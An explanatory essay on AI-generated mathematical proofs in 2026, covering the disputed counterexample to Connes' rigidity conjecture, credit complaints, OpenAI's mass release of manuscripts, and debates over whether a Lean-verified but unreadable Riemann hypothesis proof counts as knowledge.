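Mathematicians can construct an algebra L(G), called the group von Neumann algebra, from any group G. Different groups can have the same algebra. For example, the binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one group if we add them with carrying, ignoring anything carried past the second digit, and another if we add them without carrying. The groups are different because every number added to itself gives 00 in the second group but not in the first, where 01 + 01 = 10. They have the same algebra because both are commutative and have four elements, and the algebra of a finite commutative group depends only on its number of elements.

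Alain Connes conjectured that this cannot happen to groups that meet two conditions. The first, called ICC, is that the group is infinite and every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates hgh⁻¹, where h runs through the group. The second, property (T), is a form of rigidity.

OpenAI's counterexample uses carrying, as in addition, on an infinite scale. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, explains that each group in the counterexample's basic pair combines the same group H with a different commutative group. In one commutative group, every element added to itself gives 0. In the other, some elements give 0 only when four copies are added together. This difference remains in the full groups but not in their algebras.

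A critique by J. L. Nielsen appeared a day after the announcement. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”* (梦晨, 2026) reports that Nielsen had traced the 37,000 lines of Lean code and concluded that one of the groups met neither condition. Part of the objection concerned central elements, which commute with everything in the group. A central element g has only one conjugate, because hgh⁻¹ = g for every h, so a group with a central element other than the identity is not ICC. But to show that an element of the commutative part is central, a critic has to show that H leaves it unchanged.

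Nielsen formalised these objections in Lean, also without `sorry`. According to Kallel and El Louadi, OpenAI's formal theorem includes the ICC condition with its standard definition. If Nielsen had proved that the same group fails the same condition, the two proofs would contradict each other. They must therefore concern different groups or use different definitions, unless one of them relies on a soundness bug.

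Kallel and El Louadi, who took no side, still considered the dispute unresolved on 28 August. By then a mathematician at OpenAI had publicly rebutted Nielsen, and commentators had pointed out an apparent error in the critique's group theory. Some people had asked language models who was right. Kallel and El Louadi complained that, as far as they could tell, no qualified specialist had read the 223-line formal statement and explained what it meant.

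Zhou's paper is important to the underlying question because it gives a different counterexample, which Zhou had drafted by 27 July, before OpenAI announced its own. Zhou's construction uses the same commutative group as OpenAI's but changes how H acts on it. The paper also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T). Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped to find Zhou's construction, so the two results are not completely independent, but Zhou checked the argument and wrote it out for other specialists.

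If Zhou's proof is correct, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's proof is wrong. But Zhou gives only one pair of groups, so the result cannot confirm OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family. Zhou writes that the conjecture had come to seem too broad as mathematicians found more groups with property (T), so a counterexample is not surprising.

Nielsen had not conceded by 13 September. The seventeenth version of the critique, which theHigherGeometer shared that day, still ended by calling the conjecture open. Weisstein's reference entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, lists the conjecture as disproved, but such an entry doesn't show that anyone has checked the proof. Zhou's counterexample is the best reason to think Weisstein is right.

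### Complaints about credit

OpenAI first announced that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that specialists disagreed. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that a key argument in the sphere-packing result came from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and accused the company of plagiarism. Fournier-Facio found that the main step in the non-sofic proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the manuscript, and blamed the company's publicity instead. OpenAI later corrected the announcement.

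These complaints do not suggest that the proofs are wrong. Tracing an idea to an earlier paper can make a proof easier to check, because other people may already have read and used the idea. But when an AI system leaves out citations, readers have to trace the ideas themselves. Similar disputes continued in September, when outside mathematicians' unpublished work became an issue in OpenAI's announcement on the Navier–Stokes equations (Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026)).

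### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. They cover 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports 377 results. OpenAI claimed to have completely solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

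The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because one sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. That makes 17 known problems within four days, or about 2% of the manuscripts if each was in a different one. The true share could be much higher, since few people could have read more than a small part of the release by then.

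Buzzard notes on Xena that the three withdrawn papers had no Lean code, so the kernel could not have caught the sign error. The counts of formal proofs are hard to reconcile. Buzzard says that about 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code, but he also counts 290 theorems with code. For about 38 of those theorems, the code does not state the main theorem. That leaves about 252, or 35% of 722 if each theorem belongs to a different paper. Leech and colleagues say that 42% came with a complete formal proof. They may have counted something different, or included code that proves only part of a paper.

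Some of the formal statements are easy to review. One paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. Other papers are harder to judge because they depend on other results in the release. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new papers, so a serious error in either would leave the result unproved.

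More than a month after the release, Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers, nobody had yet done the work needed to answer his four questions. He had no reason to expect that the papers would fail.

### More claims than readers

Kallel and El Louadi use two limits to describe the problem. If a company has a yearly budget of *B* and each claim costs *g* to produce, it can make at most *B*/*g* claims a year. If the specialists in a field can spare *H* hours a year and each audit takes *a* hours, they can audit at most *H*/*a* claims a year.

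The cost of a claimed result should include failed attempts. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each October result used $100 to $1,000 of computing, and report that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. That is nearly 11 problems per result, so if failures cost as much as successes, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on one field and each claim costs $5,000. Suppose also that the field has 20 specialists who can each spare 50 hours a year, and that an audit takes 25 hours. The table shows what happens as these numbers change. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

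| Change | Claims per year | Audits per year | Share audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| A claim costs $500 | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| An audit takes 5 hours | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Specialists have twice as many hours | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |

When claims become ten times easier to produce, specialists need to do ten times as many audits to check the same share of them. Even then, the number of unaudited claims rises from 160 a year in the first row to 1,600 in the last.

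Kallel and El Louadi argue that neither H nor a will change quickly enough. First Proof suggests that H can rise if somebody pays for it. Audit times also vary widely. The audit of the Jacobian counterexample was short, and experts had already reviewed the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians don't need to audit every claim, since they can start with those they want to use.

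Kallel and El Louadi also contrast the unit distance result, which people settled within a day, with the Connes dispute, which lasted weeks. They conclude that formal proofs leave the hardest part of checking to a few experts. But OpenAI had let experts read the unit distance proof before announcing the result, so the difference is partly due to when they started reading. Although a company can't create specialists, it can pay them to check a proof and give them time to do so before the announcement.

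### A referee's advice to an outsider

Journals faced a version of this problem before AI, because amateurs often send them proofs of famous conjectures. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted one in 2026. It claimed that nine different square numbers cannot form a 3 × 3 magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that the journal returned the paper without a full review. The reviewer explained that proofs of this claim almost always contain a subtle mistake, and that few number theorists would agree to look for it. The reviewer advised Fukui to formalise the argument in Lean with the help of AI if he believed it.

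Fukui had never used Lean but took the advice. The proof was split into cases by how many distinct prime factors of the entries leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. With AI agents writing most of the code, Fukui completed the cases with up to two such primes. The step to more primes failed because it required certain expressions never to be squares, and the manuscript had shown only that they were not squares of polynomials. This is a weaker property. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square.

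Fukui noticed this gap himself when he had to write the missing claim as an explicit assumption in Lean and saw that the 60-page manuscript contained no proof of it. The formal version proves that the theorem follows if the assumption is true, so another mathematician could start from that claim instead of reading all 60 pages.

The reviewer had made a reasonable prediction without finding an error, and had left most of the checking to the author. A journal could ask the same of an AI company, which could do it more easily. Authors without good AI tools would find it harder, and somebody would still have to read the formal statement. Fukui also doubts that Lean removes every disadvantage of being unknown. The kernel checks every author's proof in the same way, but dozens of people ran Alpöge's files within a day, and Fukui doesn't know whether they would have done so for a stranger.

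## Is a correct proof enough if nobody understands it?

In November 2026, the people who ran Levent Alpöge's files could confirm that his proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct without understanding it. Nobody could explain the whole argument at that point. Quanta Magazine quoted Alpöge admitting that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Mathematicians disagree about how much such a proof is worth and what its author still owes them.

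### What a certificate is worth

The Lean and Mathlib communities treated checking the proof and explaining it as separate jobs. They said they were fully confident in the proof and looked forward to the work of explaining its new ideas.

De Millo and Lipton, writing that month about OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, reject this division. They argue that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". In 1979 they called a proof a message, and they think a Lean certificate carries only one bit of information, whether the proof passed. Even if the formal statement is right and the checker is perfect, a graduate student can't learn a new technique from that bit.

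They also doubt that knowing only whether a theorem is true is worth much. Mathematicians have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and De Millo and Lipton point out that these results stay valid even if the hypothesis is false. But nobody can rely on their conclusions until somebody proves the hypothesis.

Easwaran's random test for primes shows the difference. A number n that is not prime can pass the test if the tester happens to choose only numbers that don't reveal this. The generalized Riemann hypothesis implies that if n is not prime, some choice no larger than 2(ln n)² reveals it, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 100-digit number, that limit is about 106,000. A computer can try every choice up to the limit, and if none reveals that n is not prime, then n is prime. Anyone can repeat the calculation without trusting the tester. Before November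 2026, this was a proof only if one assumed the hypothesis. Mathematicians already had other ways to prove that a number is prime, but knowing one bit, that the hypothesis is true, makes this conditional proof complete, even if nobody understands where the bit came from.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, takes a position between these two. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he believes results Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

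Friedman borrows an exercise from the mathematician David Bessis to show what studying a claim adds. The exercise is to picture a straight line that meets a circle at three points. Failing to do so helps to convince you that two is the maximum. The reason is that substituting the line's equation into the circle's produces a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions. The same reasoning shows that a line meets a curve with a cubic equation at most three times, unless the whole line lies on the curve. Someone who had only a certificate that the claim about the circle is true would not learn this.

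By Friedman's standard, however, probably nobody knows that the classification of finite simple groups is correct, and most mathematicians don't know many of the theorems they cite. Trusting a checker also differs from trusting a famous author, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check. Friedman's standard describes what it takes for one person to understand a theorem, but a whole field could not apply it before using a result.

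### From a solution to shared knowledge

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) divides solving a problem into five stages. Somebody finds a proof, somebody verifies it, and somebody explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it, meaning they accept it and use it in their own work. Eventually the result enters the textbooks, often with a better proof.

Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, argues that counting solved problems used to be a reasonable way to measure progress because people who solved a hard problem usually also developed new techniques, trained students and wrote explanations. AI can solve problems without doing these other things, so proofs pile up faster than people can explain or absorb them. He thinks that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they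 can give experts a clear, correct and properly attributed talk about it.

De Millo and Lipton propose nearly the same test. They want AI companies to submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send somebody who can explain the result, defend its definitions and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so companies don't need an invitation. De Millo and Lipton say posting files online doesn't count as submitting a result to the mathematical community, and the company has to show why its result deserves attention.

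"Incomplete" describes the Riemann proof better than "not a proof" does. People could use the theorem immediately, and others could supply the explanation later.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Tao listed three new results in order of how well people had digested them, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

- Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up in finite time.
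- Alpöge and Buckmaster had a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force. Their strategy was clear. They used a computer to find an approximate solution, then proved that there was an exact one nearby. But the paper still needed proper writing.
- Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean.

All three results came with Lean code, so the order reflects how much people could learn from each proof rather than how certain it was.

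In September, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that he feared AI would solve the Navier–Stokes problem in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Engineers and weather forecasters can already simulate fluids well, so a solution would not change their work much. Mathematicians mainly hoped to learn from solving the problem. If the first proof is an unreadable one by AI, nobody else can get credit for solving the problem first, so fewer people may look for a proof that teaches them something.

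De Millo and Lipton agree with this warning but think Tao exaggerates how much mathematicians care about being first. They cite the prime number theorem, which puts the number of primes up to x at roughly x/ln x. Half a century after the first proof, Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found one that used only elementary methods, and mathematicians greatly admired it. This shows that a solved problem can still attract good work. But the prime number theorem is one of the most famous results in mathematics, and an obscure problem with an unreadable solution may be forgotten.

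### What people have explained about the Riemann proof

Alpöge had a written version of his argument but held it back because he considered it "slop". He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long. A few days later he said that this had been a joke and that it was about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). At 30 pages a day, it would take about five and a half years to read.

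The general plan of the proof is easier to follow. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, starts from a measure of how the primes are distributed:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The constant γ is about 0.577. The terms after the sum subtract its expected size, so G(y) measures how far the primes depart from their expected pattern.

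Each zero in the Riemann hypothesis adds a wave to G. If the zero has real part β, its wave's height grows like y to the power β. If the hypothesis is true, then apart from a constant and some negligible terms, all the waves together never exceed about 0.046√y. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that eventually grew far larger than that. At y = 10¹⁰⁰, y to the power 0.6 is ten billion times √y.

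Waves go up as well as down, so it is enough to show that G never rises too high. Roughly, the proof shows that some combinations of sums like G stay below a bound only slightly larger than √y over long ranges. This rules out zeros with real part above 1/2. Every zero with real part β comes with one whose real part is 1 − β, so there are none below 1/2 either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the upper bound. The proof uses long chains of "theta lifts", which turn highly symmetric functions of one kind into functions of another. For sums up to x, a chain has about √x lifts. The proof also draws on so many other areas that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted by Quanta Magazine, said it contained basically all the number theory of the past 50 years.

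People began to explain and simplify the proof almost immediately. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November, written with the help of three AI systems, and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. He derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller estimates. He proves the smaller estimates using known theorems, but he only reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses and doesn't prove any of them outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted their shorter Lean proof, which has a 76,000-line edition and a 300,000-line edition meant to be more readable.

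On 2 December, Holtz (2026) built on all this work to give a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. She needs to know the sizes of certain sums over primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, but she does not derive the arithmetic bound her argument requires. Readers of these accounts can therefore see how the hypothesis follows from a bound on the primes, but they still have to rely on Lean for the bound itself. According to Torres, Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the main ideas will take years.

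Rubinstein, Sernau and Holtz could start simplifying the proof because Alpöge had released his code. If he had waited until he could give an expert talk on the whole proof, they would have started later. This is a good argument for letting people post a verified proof before they understand it. But nobody is obliged to read a posted proof. Volunteers came forward because this was the Riemann hypothesis. A company that posts hundreds of less famous results can't expect the same help, so it should pay for more of the explaining itself.

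### What understanding adds to error correction

A person who understands a proof can notice that the theorem is about the wrong objects. De Millo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the formula fails for a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole sealed inside it, which has twice as many of each and gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. It also fails for a picture frame, which gives 0.

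One common proof removes a face and flattens the rest of the surface onto a plane. Someone who follows this step will see that it doesn't work for a picture frame, so the theorem needs a condition that excludes such shapes. Lean would also reject the proof if the definition included picture frames. But if the definition allowed only cubes, Lean would accept the proof without detecting that the author had meant to include pyramids.

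Understanding also helps people use a theorem correctly later. Someone who remembers why a result holds is more likely to notice when a paper applies it to a case it doesn't cover. This protection is far from perfect, though. Norbert Roby, for example, misquoted a theorem he had proved himself.

An author who knows what the faulty part of a proof was supposed to do can often repair it, as Babai did. If a soundness bug invalidated a proof that nobody understood, people would probably have to ask an AI system for another one. This might work, since Axiom's agents found a new proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem when the published one failed. Mathematicians therefore need understanding less for repairs than they used to, but without it they depend on whoever owns the AI.

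A readable text doesn't always show readers where to look for errors. Tao complains that AI systems often write at length about trivial steps and pass quickly over new ones. He also thinks that a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which help referees see where to slow down. A text in which every step sounds equally easy gives them few such signs.

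Once the formal statement and the checker are sound, understanding the proof adds almost nothing to our confidence that the theorem is true. Suppose that after all the checks there is still a one in 100,000 chance that a theorem is false. If a reader who catches nine in ten errors finds none, that chance falls to about one in a million, a difference that would affect hardly any decision. If the same reader finds no error in an unchecked manuscript that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance falls to about 1%, which matters a great deal.

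De Millo and Lipton's worries about wrong definitions hardly apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had examined its short formal statement long before anyone proved it. They apply much more to a result such as the one on spherical codes in OpenAI's August release, because the file for that result contains 60 definitions of its own.

### What the written rules require

Most journals and archives wrote their rules for papers in which a person explains the argument. Under the *Annals of Mathematics* statement on computer-assisted proofs, which predates proofs written by AI, referees check the human part of a proof in the usual way. They might not read the code line by line, but they examine the safeguards against errors. A proof like Alpöge's, which exists only as code, has no human part for referees to check.

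In January 2023 arXiv told authors to report significant use of AI text generators and not to list an AI system as an author. It also told them that they are fully responsible for everything in their papers, however they produced it. An author can meet all these conditions without understanding the proof in their paper.

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published in June 2026, gives more detailed advice. It contains 23 recommendations, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Tao quotes several of those addressed to individual mathematicians:

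- Papers should have a section that discloses which tools and computing resources the authors used.
- Authors should make reviewing easier by giving complete references, and formal proofs where feasible.
- Credit and responsibility should stay with people.
- Authors should actively look for the sources of an AI system's ideas, and say so if they can't give proper credit.

Tao discloses in his essay that he used AI to search the literature, make diagrams, complete text and turn his slides into a paper.

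OpenAI's October manuscripts fit poorly with the recommendation about responsibility. Friedman objects that they name only "OpenAI" as the author, which is highly unusual in mathematics. A company can accept responsibility for a paper, but a reader with a question about one step needs to know which person can answer it.

Experts reportedly now screen some of these manuscripts before release. De Millo and Lipton also object to this, because they consider it a serious breach of peer-review ethics for a company to choose its own referees. Their complaint would be fair if OpenAI presented the screening as independent peer review. But mathematicians have always shown drafts to colleagues they chose, and early readers made the unit distance result much easier for everyone else to check. A company can avoid the problem by naming these readers, saying what they checked and leaving the later refereeing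 to a journal.

Disclosure rules work only if following them doesn't put authors at a disadvantage. Tao wants to avoid "at all costs" a situation where authors hide their use of AI because they fear criticism. Suppose a hiring committee counts a paper with disclosed AI help as half a paper. Suppose also that people catch one in ten of the authors who hide such help, and that the committee then ignores the paper. An author who discloses the help gets credit for half a paper, while one who hides it gets credit for 0.9 of a paper on average. If the committee instead gave full credit to papers with disclosed help, authors would do better by disclosing it.

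Hiding the use of AI would also make errors harder to find. A referee who doesn't know that an AI system wrote an argument might use the same system to check it, and the system could miss the same mistake again. The referee also wouldn't know to look carefully for missing citations.

Journals still need a way to handle large numbers of weak papers. Tao suggests they could use software to flag submissions with inadequate verification, missing credit or incoherent explanations, though he doesn't think it can replace human referees. Authors could not avoid this check by hiding how they wrote the paper, because it would be based on the paper itself.
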